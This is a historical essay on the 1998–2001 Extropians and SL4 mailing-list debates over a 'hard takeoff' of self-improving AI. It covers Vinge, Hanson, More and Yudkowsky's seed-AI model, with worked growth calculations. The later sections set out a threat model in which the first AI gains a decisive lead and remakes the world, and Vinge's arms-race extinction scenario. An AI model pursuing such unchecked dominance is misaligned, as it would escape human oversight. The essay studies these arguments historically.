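# Early criticism of the hard takeoff claim on the Extropians and SL4 mailing lists, 1998 to 2001

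## The two mailing lists and the 1998 discussion of Vinge's singularity

Between 1998 and 2001, subscribers to two email lists argued over what would happen once somebody built an artificial intelligence about as capable as a human being. Some expected a hard takeoff, in which such a machine would improve itself until it was vastly superhuman within hours, days or months. In a soft takeoff, this would take years, decades or a century. The older list, Extropians, belonged to the Extropy Institute, an organisation of people who hoped that technology would let humanity overcome its biological limits. The newer one, SL4, started in 2000. The most organised round of criticism came in September 1998, when the economist Robin Hanson ran a written discussion, open to everyone on the Extropians list, about the "singularity", an idea of the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge.

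### The Extropians list and what its members had read

About 2,000 people sent some 130,000 messages to Extropians over roughly eight years, according to *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, a post introducing a searchable edition of the archive. They wrote about Mars, cryonics, morality, politics, AI and nanotechnology, which on these lists meant machines that build objects molecule by molecule. The post quotes Wikipedia's list of notable members, among them the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, the programmer Hal Finney and Julian Assange, later of WikiLeaks. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wanted to build a self-improving AI, was another. His April 1999 announcement, *LIST: Singularitarians*, described Extropians at its best as very intelligent people "throwing off sparkles of concentrated future shock". He also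 passed on three standing complaints about it: too little talk of what to do now, nobody with the resources to do it, and too many poor posts.

The singularity was a natural subject there because it had led some subscribers to the list. One member, who wrote *Remembrance of things transhuman* in July 1999, had read Vinge and then *Mind Children* by the roboticist Hans Moravec, which suggested that something much like Vinge's singularity might be close. By July 1998 subscribers were already arguing about whether anyone could predict anything beyond the singularity. In a thread that month titled *The Singularity*, one subscriber wanted to see prediction textbooks with formulas derived from first principles. Hanson offered a paper of his own that had such formulas, and added that equations capture only a tiny fraction of what people know.

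The underlying argument dates from 1965, when the statistician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that outdoes people at every intellectual task. Designing machines is an intellectual task, so this machine would design better machines than people can, those would design better ones again, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought it more likely than not that somebody would build one before 2000. His argument gives the order of events but not the time between them, and nearly all the later disputes on the two lists were about that time.

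Vinge (1993) took up Good's reasoning in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute sponsored in March 1993. He forecast that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He used "singularity" for the point at which that intelligence arrives, because progress after it would be far less understandable to humans than any progress before. Vinge thought Good had captured the essence of the runaway but had not followed it to its most disturbing consequence, that such a machine would be no more a tool of humankind than humans are the tools of rabbits. He also expected the change to come very fast, and Hanson wanted him to defend that expectation.

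### How Hanson ran the discussion

Hanson, then a health-policy scholar at Berkeley, thought that people talked about the singularity constantly but never stayed on one point long enough to test it. He therefore invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's version of the idea in up to 1,500 words each (Hanson, 1998, *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*). When he announced the plan to the list on 17 August, in *Upcoming Vinge Singularity Discussion*, thirteen had commented and Vinge had agreed to reply to them by 1 September. Vinge, the commentators and anyone else who wanted to join would then debate publicly for two weeks.

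When a subscriber asked whether his students could take part, Hanson answered that they could, since the list was open to all, but that he wanted a deeper critical discussion than usual, not a meet-the-author session. He arranged for Vinge and the commentators to receive every message with "singularity" in its subject line. In the notice that set the dates, *Vinge Discussion will be 9/6-19*, Vinge also warned that his teaching term might make his replies slow or brief.

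The thirteen who wrote comments were:

- Gregory Benford
- Nick Bostrom
- David Brin
- Damien Broderick
- Alexander Chislenko
- Robin Hanson
- Peter McCluskey
- Max More
- Michael Nielsen
- Mitchell Porter
- Anders Sandberg
- Damien Sullivan
- Eliezer Yudkowsky

Benford, Brin and Broderick were science-fiction writers, Nielsen worked on quantum computing, and More had co-founded the Extropy Institute. Hanson invited Good, Minsky, Drexler, Finney, the physicist Freeman Dyson and the economists Hal Varian and Brad De Long, but none of them sent a comment, though Finney did join the open discussion.

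Moravec was not one of the thirteen commenters, though Hanson invited him too. *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 1999), a page of equations in which computers speed up their own improvement, is dated February 1999, five months after the discussion closed. Hanson and Finney discussed it on the Extropians list that November. Nobody in September 1998 was responding to those equations, so it would be unfair to read the thirteen comments as ignoring them.

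### Why Hanson gave up

The open discussion began on 6 September, and Hanson sent two messages on the 7th. Writing as editor in *Singularity discussion has begun*, he asked people to first settle which claims they were debating, and to offer evidence and analysis instead of declaring their beliefs. In the other message, he tried to do this himself as a participant. He was mostly satisfied that Vinge did not literally mean that the world after the singularity would be "unknowable", so he turned to timing. Hanson wrote that most thoughtful people would grant that superhuman AI might remake the world over the next billion years, while Vinge suggested that this was likely to happen within a few years of the first such AI. Vinge's written reply on this point had been an analogy with evolution: humans adapt faster than natural selection because they can run simulations in their heads, and machines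 would run them faster still. Hanson thought this only restated the 1993 essay, so he asked the list what exactly Vinge was claiming about rates.

Hanson didn't get an agreed answer. People replied with their own versions of the singularity, based on nanotechnology, quantum computers, or uploads (human minds run as software). On 11 September Hanson complained that such discussions always split into a list of possibilities, none of which received enough criticism to make progress, and said he had chosen Vinge's concept to prevent this. Yudkowsky didn't see the problem. He replied that Vinge's idea was correct but too abstract for anyone to check, so somebody had to supply a specific model with assumptions that others could challenge. He offered a model based on a "seed AI", his term for a program, possibly well below human level, that could understand and rewrite itself.

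Hanson refused to let Yudkowsky's assumptions stand in for whatever Vinge had meant, because he found them too unusual. He wrote that he would be content with a consensus that Vinge "hasn't supported his vision with a coherent analysis" if Vinge couldn't or wouldn't defend his claims. Yudkowsky answered within the hour that Vinge was busy and that Hanson had mistaken the subject. Hanson was treating the singularity as a concept in Vinge's mind, but Yudkowsky wrote "I'm asking about *Earth's* Singularity," meaning an event that happens to a civilisation, which Vinge had noticed rather than invented.

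Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed less than they seemed to, since both thought that Vinge had given no analysis specific enough to test. Yudkowsky took this as a reason to build one, while Hanson took it as a finding about the state of the case. The drawback of Hanson's approach was that it made a two-week debate depend on one man who had warned that he would be short of time. Yudkowsky's approach allowed any flaw to be blamed on his particular model, leaving the general claim untouched, although he granted that a serious flaw in his version would probably count against the others.

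Vinge wrote on 15 September, and Hanson forwarded the message to the list the next morning. Vinge reduced his idea to two claims. The first was that superhuman intelligence looked like a plausible result of a few more years of technical progress, and the second was that its existence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than those of the past. He treated everything beyond that as speculation, which he enjoyed. He ranked some scenarios, though he said that betting on them was really foolish. He put a very hard takeoff first, followed by a scenario in which no singularity happens because programmers never learn to manage complexity. He gave hardly any reasons for the order.

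Hanson replied 33 minutes later. His message (Hanson 1998, in *Singularity: Vinge responds*) begins "O.K. Uncle", an American phrase for giving in. He wrote that he had wrongly assumed Vinge had a concept and an analysis specific enough to hold people's attention, when by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans". According to Hanson, Vinge also had dramatic opinions about how soon and how fast the changes would come, but did not include them in the concept and was unwilling to elaborate on them or defend them. Hanson thought Drexler was in a similar position. Drexler had published a great deal about nanotechnology but, as far as Hanson knew, had not publicly defended his private views on how quickly it would arrive and change things.

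This was a little harsh on Vinge, who had offered the evolutionary analogy. But Hanson had asked for a reason to expect years instead of centuries, and the analogy didn't supply one because it included no rates. Vinge wrote once more, on 19 September, to explain why he preferred the word "singularity" to "horizon".

With Vinge out of the argument, Hanson went back to Yudkowsky, who by then seemed to him the only participant willing to defend explosive growth. Yudkowsky objected that Moravec and Drexler also believed in the strong version. On 18 September, Hanson asked why, if so many agreed, he could find no published analysis in favour of explosive growth, meaning one that an editor had reviewed. Vinge's essay was in print, both in NASA's proceedings and, slightly changed, in the *Whole Earth Review*, so Hanson must have been stressing the word "analysis". Yudkowsky had written that the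 valid reasons for his view were accessible only through technical knowledge. Hanson replied that he had enough of it to follow any reasons Yudkowsky gave, and that a technical argument would have to make phrases like "short time", "rapidly" and "self-sustaining" more precise. He saw no need to consider arguments against the claim until somebody clarified it and offered at least one argument for it. He had not followed this rule himself, since he had already published objections among the thirteen comments.

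Hanson wrote in his closing note of 21 September that the discussion had ended on the night of Saturday the 19th. In his later introduction he gave the date as the 20th, which is also the date of the last of the fifteen posts he selected for readers in Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998). He hoped the discussion had "helped somewhat to clarify the state of the debate".

### SL4

Seven months later Yudkowsky opened his own list for people who wanted to bring the singularity about. He approved each member personally and sent general debate about the singularity back to Extropians, but his second list, SL4, allowed argument. Its name stands for "Shock Level Four", the top of his scale for how strange a future a person can contemplate calmly. Rice, in *Timeline of the rationality community*, dates the first email to 6 February 2000 and cites the list's own index. The list therefore began between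 Yudkowsky's essay "The Plan to Singularity", dated 1 January, and the founding of his Singularity Institute on 27 July, according to *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, which uses the organisation's later name.

Anyone could join Extropians and post about almost anything. SL4 had moderators, and Yudkowsky described it in 2002 as a "topic focus" list rather than a "free speech" list, with a preference for advanced topics over the basics. According to the SL4 site, its chat room was sometimes friendly to newcomers, unlike the mailing list. As a result, SL4's members probably tended to take superhuman AI for granted, but they still disagreed about how quickly it would develop. Ben Goertzel, a member by October 2000, was developing an AI system named Webmind. By Yudkowsky's account, Goertzel expected a superhuman AI to grow slowly and to work within a human economy. Yudkowsky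 hoped to talk him out of this view.

The lists overlapped, and Yudkowsky kept writing to both. In November 2000, when the managers of Extropians proposed vetting new subscribers, he protested that barriers to entry would kill what had become a "major rendezvous point for futurists".

### What survives

At least three copies of the Extropians archive are online. One, on the site of list member Wei Dai, ends about a year and a half before the successor list's archive begins, but this gap falls after the arguments of 1998 to 2001. Small pieces of text from those years are also missing. Wei Dai's copy of the "O.K. Uncle" message omits the last word of a sentence in the Vinge passage that Hanson was quoting. Another copy has lost email and web addresses, and the name of the list in Yudkowsky's 1999 announcement now appears only as empty quotation marks. Most of the links in the old messages are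 dead. Wei Dai's domain also hosts a mirror of the SL4 site. Yudkowsky asked members of the restricted list of 1999 not to publish or quote its posts, so the public argument for that year is, in practice, the one on Extropians.

The discussion itself is better preserved. Hanson's own pages still have all thirteen comments, Vinge's reply to them and the fifteen selected posts. *A critical discussion of Vinge's singularity concept* (Brin, Broderick and colleagues, 2013), a chapter of *The Transhumanist Reader*, reprints only eight of the thirteen comments. It omits those by Benford, McCluskey, Porter, Sullivan and Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky's comment made the most emphatic case for a hard takeoff of any submitted.

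## What the claim of a hard takeoff said

### Three claims under one word

Hanson probably got no agreed answer about speed partly because "singularity" covered several claims at once, so people could defend one by talking about another. Bostrom separated three of them in his comment. Verticality is the claim that technology will at some point advance extremely fast. Superintelligence is the claim that minds greater than human ones will exist. Unpredictability is the claim that nobody today can know much about the world afterwards. Bostrom thought Vinge believed all three but couldn't tell whether they were all part of Vinge's definition. If one of them turned out false, people could still argue over whether a singularity had happened.

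The three claims need not all be true together. Bostrom himself expected nanotechnology without superintelligence to bring very fast progress by the standards of the time, though he thought several years would pass before people made most things with it. Max More imagined millions of human-level minds running at enormous speed and working together on science, and he expected impressively swift improvements from them but no radical break. By Vinge's own count, critics objected most often to the claim of unpredictability, but that claim has no bearing on speed, since change at any speed can be baffling or easy to follow.

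Of the three, only Verticality is about speed. Vinge replied to Bostrom that it was "just a plausible side effect" of creating superintelligence. A hard takeoff is a narrower idea, since it describes how quickly an AI gets smarter rather than how quickly technology as a whole advances. An AI could in principle become vastly superhuman in a week but still have to wait thirty years for people to build the factories it wanted.

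### Vinge's version

In his 1993 essay, Vinge expected the runaway to go faster than any earlier technical revolution. He thought whatever set it off would probably surprise even the researchers, who might believe they were only adjusting some parameters. He wrote that "a month or two (or a day or two)" later, humanity would be in what he called the Post-Human era. He admitted he had only analogies to offer, chiefly the rise of humankind among the animals. In *Singular Visionary*, an interview for *Wired* (Kelly, 1995), Vinge said the leap from machines as smart as people to smarter ones was only a small one, and gave no interval beyond "soon thereafter".

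The size of the leap depends on what "smarter" means. In the essay, Vinge used "weak superhumanity" for a mind no better than a human one that simply runs faster. He doubted that a dog's mind, run at very high speed for the equivalent of a thousand years, would arrive at any human insight. He used "strong superhumanity" for a different quality of thought, and based his guesses about the future on this strong form. Even Max More granted that weak superhumanity would probably follow easily from human-level AI, because somebody would only have to speed the AI up. People who expected a hard takeoff claimed that strong superhumanity would also follow, almost at once.

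Hanson tried to restate Vinge's reasoning as a testable claim, that progress speeds up as processors do. He immediately saw a problem, because processors had become far faster over the previous century without much increase in the rate of progress. Vinge never said whether he accepted the paraphrase.

It isn't clear who first used the phrase "hard takeoff". The earliest use found so far is in Vinge's replies to the thirteen commentators, published by 7 September 1998. He wrote that a hard take-off during an arms race would be one of the few really deadly developments, but didn't define the term. Hanson's comment quotes his earlier mention of a "soft take-off" lasting "about a century".

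The meanings of "hard" and "soft" takeoff later shifted. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, Vinge (2005) described a soft takeoff as one that takes years, and people might disagree about when it began and ended. He suggested that a hard takeoff might take less than 100 hours, without obvious precursors. By those definitions, a six-month takeoff is neither hard nor soft, although anybody arguing in 1998 would have considered it very fast. The broader usage, which still counts a takeoff lasting months as hard, fits the 1998 argument better.

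Vinge was more specific in the message of 15 September 1998 that Hanson forwarded to the list. He divided possible futures into no singularity, a hard takeoff and a soft takeoff, and said that many mechanisms could lead to each. For AI, he noted a "high possibility of a hard takeoff". Intelligence amplification, in which people become smarter by working closely with computers, might develop slowly and then turn explosive. The gentlest route was "Metaman", the writer Gregory Stock's idea that humanity and its machines already form something like a single organism. Vinge ranked a very hard takeoff "with fine-grained distribution" first, no singularity second, and intelligence amplification and Metaman tied for third.

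He left a fifth place blank. He ranked the scenarios without giving probabilities, so he may not have thought even the first was more likely than not. He also didn't explain "fine-grained distribution". In 1993 he had imagined computers embedded in so many objects, and so well networked, that human artefacts as a whole might seem to wake up together, and he probably meant something similar. If so, his first scenario differed from the one people now usually associate with a hard takeoff, in which a single program in a single laboratory improves itself.

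The runner-up is almost the opposite of the favourite, and both depend on whether people can get very complex software to work. In his replies to the commentators, Vinge had stated the pessimistic case as a mock law, "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", under which the maximum possible effectiveness of a software system is proportional to the logarithm of the effectiveness of its hardware. Each doubling of hardware power would therefore raise that maximum by the same fixed amount. If hardware doubled in power every two years, after twenty years it would be 1,024 times as powerful, but the maximum for software would have risen by only ten equal steps. Software would improve too slowly for any kind of takeoff.

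Vinge didn't claim that the Counterpoint was a true principle, and he conceded that he had given "effectiveness" no quantitative meaning. He said a continuing series of failed large software projects would be a sign that it held. If the builders of the most powerful systems turned to non-deterministic methods that resembled biology more than engineering, a singularity was probably on its way. He hoped for a soft takeoff, which he thought would be far safer.

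### Yudkowsky's seed AI

Yudkowsky proposed a mechanism for a hard takeoff, which Vinge had not done. He developed it largely in response to More, who did not doubt that someone would eventually build human-level AI but saw no reason why drastically smarter minds should follow immediately. More pointed out that people already have human-level intelligence, and cognitive scientists had not managed to use it to make anyone smarter. In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky (1998) called this the best objection anyone had raised.

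His answer relates three quantities. Power is the computing hardware the AI can use, efficiency is how much intelligence the program gets out of a given amount of power, and intelligence includes skill at programming. In the short term the AI's power is fixed, or at least has a ceiling, even if that ceiling is the whole Internet, so the AI has to improve itself by becoming more efficient. A smarter program is better at optimising its own code, and the improved code makes it smarter again on the same machines. Nobody has to design a chip or build a factory between rounds, and the process can start with a program far below human level.

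How far the loop can raise a program's intelligence depends on how large each gain is compared with the one before. Suppose the first improvement adds ten units of intelligence and each later one adds half as much as the one before. The gains are then 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, and their total never exceeds 20. If each gain is nine-tenths of the one before, the total never exceeds 100. If each is at least as large as the one before, the total grows without limit. Yudkowsky didn't use these numbers, but they illustrate the distinction he drew. In his terms, a program whose gains die away has "bottlenecked", and the "Transcend Point" is where each gain becomes large enough to keep the process going.

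In his reply to Hanson on 8 September, Yudkowsky concluded from this that a seed AI's history would be "a series of sharp snaps and bottlenecks". Each gain in intelligence either adds enough efficiency to keep the self-improvement going or it doesn't, and he saw little room in between. While the program is stuck, it improves only slowly, as people rework the code or add hardware. Once it gets past the obstacle, it improves rapidly until it meets the next one. Hanson had asked him for evidence from other cases of growing intelligence, and he answered that there were none of the right kind. Evolution had optimised humans, whereas a seed AI would improve itself. He thought that even if people took control of their own genetics, the process would still be roundabout and follow a very different course.

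In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky guessed that the worst bottleneck was architecture, the overall plan of how a mind's parts fit together. A program must understand its own architecture to write itself new abilities. Otherwise it can only tune what it already has. His precedent was EURISKO, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat, whose acknowledged weakness was that it could not program new domains for itself. Yudkowsky therefore expected AI to stall for a long time somewhere below human level, then jump straight past it. The jump would halt only when the AI was intelligent enough to build things very rapidly, which for him meant with nanotechnology. He wrote that he attached "no great force" to the idea that architecture was the last obstacle.

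Yudkowsky argued that the jump wouldn't stop at the human level, where More expected trouble, because an AI with every human ability would already be well beyond human. It would combine conscious thought with the speed and accuracy of ordinary software. He pictured the chess champion Garry Kasparov merged with Deep Blue, the computer that had beaten him the year before. This player would wonder how to get a queen to a certain square and, a fraction of a second later, would have examined a million moves. An AI might also have a built-in feel for program code, much as the visual cortex gives people a feel for shapes, and would then write code far better than the programmers who made it.

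He also took the other possibility seriously. All humans operate at roughly the same level, which might be a coincidence or might mark a barrier that stops every kind of mind. He wrote that, put this way, More's view began to sound almost inevitable. But he argued that humans don't wire their own brains. An algorithm that the genes set up does the wiring, so any barrier lies in that algorithm and is little evidence of what a mind could do with access to its own code. He still allowed that an AI with just the wrong balance of power and efficiency might stay at human level for years, up to a limit of ten. Ten years at human level followed by a sudden jump would count as a soft takeoff if measured by total time.

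This is the most careful argument for a hard takeoff that anyone produced in 1998, but it has a gap at the point Hanson was examining. Yudkowsky is right that a gain either sustains the reaction or doesn't, but a reaction that isn't sustained can still produce a good deal of steady growth. If each improvement is 99 per cent as large as the one before, the ten-unit gain eventually grows to 1,000 units, and the program needs 69 rounds to get halfway. That takes less than three days if a round lasts an hour, and nearly six years if it lasts a month. Yudkowsky more or less conceded the point to Hanson when he wrote that the AI might be slow enough for people to watch the snap "in slow motion". His mechanism gives the shape of the growth curve, but it produces a hard takeoff only if each round runs at software speed, which he assumed.

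Later writers also distinguished suddenness from speed. The Effective Altruism Forum post *what are the differences between a singularity* notes that a takeoff can be continuous and still become very fast in the end, as in the "slow takeoff" that the AI researcher Paul Christiano predicted.

On 18 September 1998 Yudkowsky told the list that, with computing power equal to a human brain and a crash programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project, he thought he could build an AI with more than human ability in science and technology within five years. The singularity would follow between one hour and one year later. With much less computing power, building the AI would probably take ten years, and he believed that a substantial fraction of the Internet as it then stood would be enough. He added that he might not be the only person able to do it. He did not base the forecast on the ever-shorter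 doubling times in his earlier essay "Staring Into the Singularity", which he now described as an illustration of positive feedback.

Yudkowsky based the five-year figure on his own design for a seed AI, which existed only as a long document. He based the interval of an hour to a year on Drexler's work on nanotechnology, which he claimed to understand no better than a good amateur would. That range is wide, since a year is nearly nine thousand times as long as an hour. But he had now made a claim about speed that could turn out wrong, which Hanson had been asking for since the 7th.

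### The argument in five premises

Nobody in 1998 set the whole argument out step by step. In its strongest form, it concludes that the first AI to reach roughly human level will go through a hard takeoff and remake the world before anyone else can catch up. To get there, one has to accept five things:

1. A machine can improve its own design.
2. Further gains do not get harder to find faster than the machine's ability to find them grows.
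3. The bottleneck in making a better mind is insight into design, and not knowledge that somebody has to gather slowly.
4. Superior thought turns quickly into power over the physical world and the economy.
5. The first such system stays ahead of all the others.

The first three concern the AI's own intelligence, and together they are enough for a hard takeoff in the strict sense. The other two extend the conclusion from the AI to the rest of the world.

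If a machine can't improve its own design, there is no loop, and AI gets better only as fast as human researchers make it better. Vinge described such a future in 1993. People would have very powerful hardware but couldn't automate the design work needed to improve it further, so hardware progress would level off early in the new century. That period would look like a golden age, but it would also be the end of progress. More computing power wouldn't help by itself. Chislenko observed in his comment that somebody who can model the mind of a small insect, and who then gets a million times the memory and processing speed, will have a lot of very fast insects. Being able to edit one's own mind may not be enough either. In *Singularity Analysis* Yudkowsky asked whether he could make himself superintelligent if he suddenly gained the power to reprogram his own neurons. He didn't know, and thought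 he would probably cripple himself by accident first.

An AI could be excellent at programming itself and still run out of improvements worth making. If improvements get harder to find faster than its ability grows, each round yields less than the one before, and the AI levels off. It could end up a little smarter than when it started or enormously smarter. Hanson raised this objection in his comment, arguing that people make the easiest improvements first. Yudkowsky's scheme includes this possibility, which he called a bottleneck, so he and Hanson disagreed about how often bottlenecks occur and how long they last.

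The assumption about insight keeps the rounds short. An AI can look for a better design by thinking, and it thinks at the speed of its hardware. If it needs facts instead, it has to read, run experiments and wait for the results, as More said even a superfast mind would have to. The loop might still take it to vast superhumanity, but over years or decades, which would be a soft takeoff. Yudkowsky thought that a mind with finer perception could make do with far less experience. In *Singularity Analysis*, he argued that six billion people who know a trillion words between them are no better off than an AI that has heard a hundred words and has worked out the concept of a letter. That is a fair point about spelling, but it is less obvious that it applies to subjects such as medicine, where researchers often have to run experiments to find out what happens.

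If superior thought doesn't turn quickly into power, the hard takeoff happens inside a computer while the world outside changes at something like its usual pace. That would be Superintelligence without Verticality. Bostrom thought that a superintelligence without nanotechnology would not turn the Earth into a giant computer in a few days, but that important features of the world might still change radically in a very short time. In Yudkowsky's account, an AI that has made its code as efficient as it can needs more hardware to keep improving, so if it can't get that hardware built quickly, its own growth will stall too.

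If the first system does not gain a lasting lead, the takeoff can still be fast, but there is no single winner. Many AIs might rise together and copy one another's improvements. Vinge's wakening network seems to be a case of this, since no one project has to be ahead of the rest. He also saw that believing in a decisive lead could be dangerous, whether or not the belief was true. In his replies to the commentators, Vinge imagined two states with military programmes to build a superhuman mind, each spying on the other and each sure that the first to succeed would win permanently. The race would come down to its final hours, with both sides taking very big risks, and he thought that this might be "a real extinction event".

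## Does each improvement in intelligence make the next one harder?

Hanson thought that people who expected an explosion had considered the AI's growing ability to find improvements but not how hard the remaining ones would be to find.

### The engineer who gets 1 per cent smarter

In his 1998 comment on Vinge, Hanson described how some people pictured the explosion, with a single engineer redesigning itself to be 1 per cent smarter at each step. They assume that intelligence multiplies productivity, so a smarter engineer finishes any given mental task sooner with the same resources. They also assume that each further 1 per cent gain is as hard as the first. Each step is then quicker than the one before, and the engineer's intelligence reaches infinity at a definite date, which is called a finite-time singularity. Exponential growth, by contrast, eventually passes any finite level but never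 reaches infinity.

Hanson disputed the assumption that improving intelligence stays equally hard. He argued that sensible engineers make the easiest improvements first, so the remaining ones are harder.

He gave no numbers, but a simple example shows how much the difficulty of each step matters. Suppose the first 1 per cent improvement takes one month. If every step is equally hard, the second takes 1/1.01 of a month, the third 1/1.01² and so on. The infinite series adds up to 1/(1 − 1/1.01) = 101 months, so the engineer becomes infinitely intelligent in under eight and a half years. If each step is 1 per cent harder than the last, the extra difficulty exactly cancels the extra intelligence, so every step takes a month and growth is exponential. If each step is 2 per cent harder than the last, it takes about 1 per cent longer, and the percentage growth rate keeps falling.

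| Added difficulty per step | First doubling of intelligence | Second doubling | Third doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | about 51 months | about 25 months | about 13 months |
| 1 per cent | about 70 months | about 70 months | about 70 months |
| 2 per cent | about 100 months | about 200 months | about 400 months |

If each step is 2 per cent harder than the last, the engineer never stops improving, but each month it adds only about 1 per cent of its starting intelligence. A difference of two percentage points in difficulty therefore determines whether intelligence becomes infinite within a decade or grows at this steady pace. Nobody in the discussion had measurements precise enough to tell which would happen.

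Rising difficulty alone doesn't rule out a hard takeoff, though. If the first step takes an hour instead of a month, and difficulty rises 1 per cent a step, the engineer is a thousand times as intelligent after 29 days, even though its growth rate never increases. If difficulty rises 2 per cent a step instead, the engineer is ten times as intelligent in a little over five weeks, but a thousandfold gain takes nearly eleven years. Hanson's objection works well against the claim that growth must accelerate. To show that takeoff would be slow, he also needed the early steps to be slow, or the difficulty to rise a good deal faster than 2 per cent a step.

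The meaning of "1 per cent smarter" is also unclear. When Yudkowsky wrote of minds with a billion times a human's raw power, Hanson objected that machines were already that much faster than people at arithmetic. He proposed measuring intelligence by the ability to solve real problems, and that ability by the income a thinker could earn. This makes the percentages meaningful, but they then also depend on everything else that affects wages, including the number of equally clever competitors.

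### What happened when people got smarter

Hanson drew his evidence from cases where people had become better at thinking or working. Students learn how to learn as well as learning more, which ought to compound, but teachers cover the most valuable concepts first, and the productivity value of further schooling eventually falls. Factory workers improve with practice, but their improvement typically slows along a power law, where each equal proportional gain requires multiplying experience by the same factor. A worker who gets a fifth faster between the thousandth unit and the two-thousandth will get another fifth faster by the four-thousandth, and another by the eight-thousandth.

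Average IQ scores had risen dramatically over the century, a trend called the Flynn effect. Hanson attributed it to better ways of thinking and teaching, and noted that the rise had been steady rather than accelerating. His last case was Moore's law, the observation that computer chips double in capacity at a regular interval, which Yudkowsky put at eighteen months. Computers had made engineers "smarter" for decades, but Moore's law had not sped up. Hanson concluded that "while engineers got smarter, their design tasks got harder."

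These cases don't all point to the same kind of growth. Schooling and factory practice show improvement slowing down. Moore's law is exponential, so the difficulty of further improvement seems to have risen only as fast as the engineers' abilities. IQ scores are hard to classify because testers define them by comparison with other people, so a steady rise in points doesn't correspond to a known percentage increase in intelligence.

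Moore's law is the most relevant of the four because it involves a real feedback loop. Better chips run better design software, which helps engineers design better chips. The loop had been running for decades without visibly accelerating, which is evidence against the claim that feedback alone is enough for an explosion. But the engineers in the loop still had ordinary human brains. If software did half of a designer's work instantly, the other half would still take as long as before. An AI that could do the whole job would not have this limit, so full automation may speed up progress more than Moore's law suggests.

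Hanson saw the same pattern in AI research. In a passage that Yudkowsky quoted in his 23 September reply, Hanson wrote that researchers came across the "big win" concepts early on and then found them less and less often.

### More's objection, fast insects and Murphy's Counterpoint

Max More objected that human-level minds already existed and had not made themselves smarter. He didn't think speed would change this, because many slower researchers could match one very fast thinker by dividing the work. A sped-up human mind would still have a limited imagination and lose track of long chains of reasoning. It might not even want to work on intelligence research. He thought fundamentally better ideas about intelligence were missing.

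More and Hanson disagreed about which steps are hard, though people often group their objections together. Hanson expected each step to be harder than the one before. More thought the first big step was the difficult one. Once a superintelligence existed, he thought, it should find it easier to create something smarter still, just as people are better placed to create a superintelligence than any animal is to create a human. On More's assumptions, a takeoff could stay slow for a long time and then speed up, although he allowed that enormous improvements could take years, decades or even centuries.

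More's evidence is also weaker than it looks, because cognitive scientists may have failed for either of two reasons. They may not have known how to improve a mind, or they may have known something useful but had no way to rewire a living brain. Yudkowsky leaned towards the second explanation, claiming in *Singularity Analysis* that human intelligence was easy to enhance by giving more neurons to a particular mental ability. He thought evolution had not done so because the extra food those neurons require outweighs their benefit. He relied on evidence he had personally witnessed and admitted that the claim was difficult to prove formally, so it gave More little reason to change his mind. An AI that could read and edit its own code would avoid the problem of access, but it would still need better ideas about how to improve itself.

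Chislenko was describing the same gap when he remarked that a million times more computing power would turn a simulated insect into a lot of very fast insects. He thought better designs would have to come either from slow humans or from automated evolution, in which a program breeds and selects variants of itself. He saw great promise in evolved programs, but many would be slow to test or too dangerous to try out, such as those that control a spacecraft or a nuclear power station.

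He also doubted that computing power was the right trend to watch. People had plotted population first, then energy use, then expansion into space, and each time they picked a curve that was about to flatten. He remembered working out with his son when the boy would be as tall as a giraffe if he kept doubling his height every five years. Vinge agreed that people do this, but answered that computing power is plausibly connected to creating superhuman intelligence, which is an independent reason to watch it.

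Yudkowsky offered the chess computer Deep Thought as a counterexample of sorts to the fast insects. He wrote that it showed enough brute-force computation can improve a simple search in quality as well as speed. This is true of programs that already contain a search worth deepening. A chess program that looks further ahead finds moves it would otherwise have missed, but an insect's mind may contain no comparable search to extend.

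Vinge's "Murphy's Counterpoint", the mock law under which software gains only a fixed amount from each doubling of hardware, is an extreme version of Chislenko's worry. Vinge offered it in reply to More, as an exercise in which he imagined that it was 2050, nobody had built even a human-level machine, and somebody had to explain why this had been obvious all along. The year-2000 computer bug would then be the first famous case of large distributed systems being "nibbled to death by rats". The mock law is not evidence of diminishing returns. But if hardware does set the maximum that software can achieve, Yudkowsky's seed AI, which was supposed to improve on fixed hardware, would benefit from rewriting its software only until it reached that maximum.

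How much gains in efficiency help depends on how far below the maximum the program starts. *Singularity Analysis* argues that it might start very far below. The first seed AI, Yudkowsky wrote, could be so crude that it needed a hundred times the computing power of a human brain. If it then became as efficient as the brain, it would need only 1 per cent of its hardware to maintain its old level of intelligence, and it could use the rest to become smarter. A hundredfold gain in efficiency amounts to about 463 successive gains of 1 per cent, and the brain proves that such efficiency is possible.

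This is probably the best reason in the 1998 material for expecting easy improvements to last a long time, even if they eventually run out. It depends on the first programs being wasteful. If human programmers wrote code more efficient than the brain's wiring, the AI would have less waste to remove, and Yudkowsky thought it might get stuck near human level this way.

### "C" being optimised by "C"

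Yudkowsky (1998) answered More on 7 September by posting extracts from this essay to the list in *Human AI to superhuman*. Hanson replied the next day that, in the human case, smarter creatures are better at carrying out any one improvement, but this advantage is offset because they try the easy big wins first. He asked why an isolated seed AI should find a very long run of easy improvements.

Yudkowsky replied to Hanson that evolution had optimised people, whereas a seed AI would improve itself. He described the first case as "A" being optimised by "B", and the second as "C" being optimised by "C".

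Hanson replied on 10 September that there had been little genetic evolution over the last 50,000 years. He said that most of the change in that time was cultural, and that cultures were as "self-enhancing" as anyone could like, since adults can choose what to teach the young. He added that AIs would have something like genes, and that selection would favour the structures that reproduced more.

Yudkowsky replied to Hanson the same day, arguing that a single program isn't evolving in the technical sense if it doesn't reproduce or undergo random mutation. He was right, but this did little for his case, because Hanson's argument about easy improvements doesn't require natural selection. On culture, Yudkowsky argued that evolution had made people smarter, and smarter people had produced more culture and larger populations, but their intelligence had not made evolution work better or increased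 itself.

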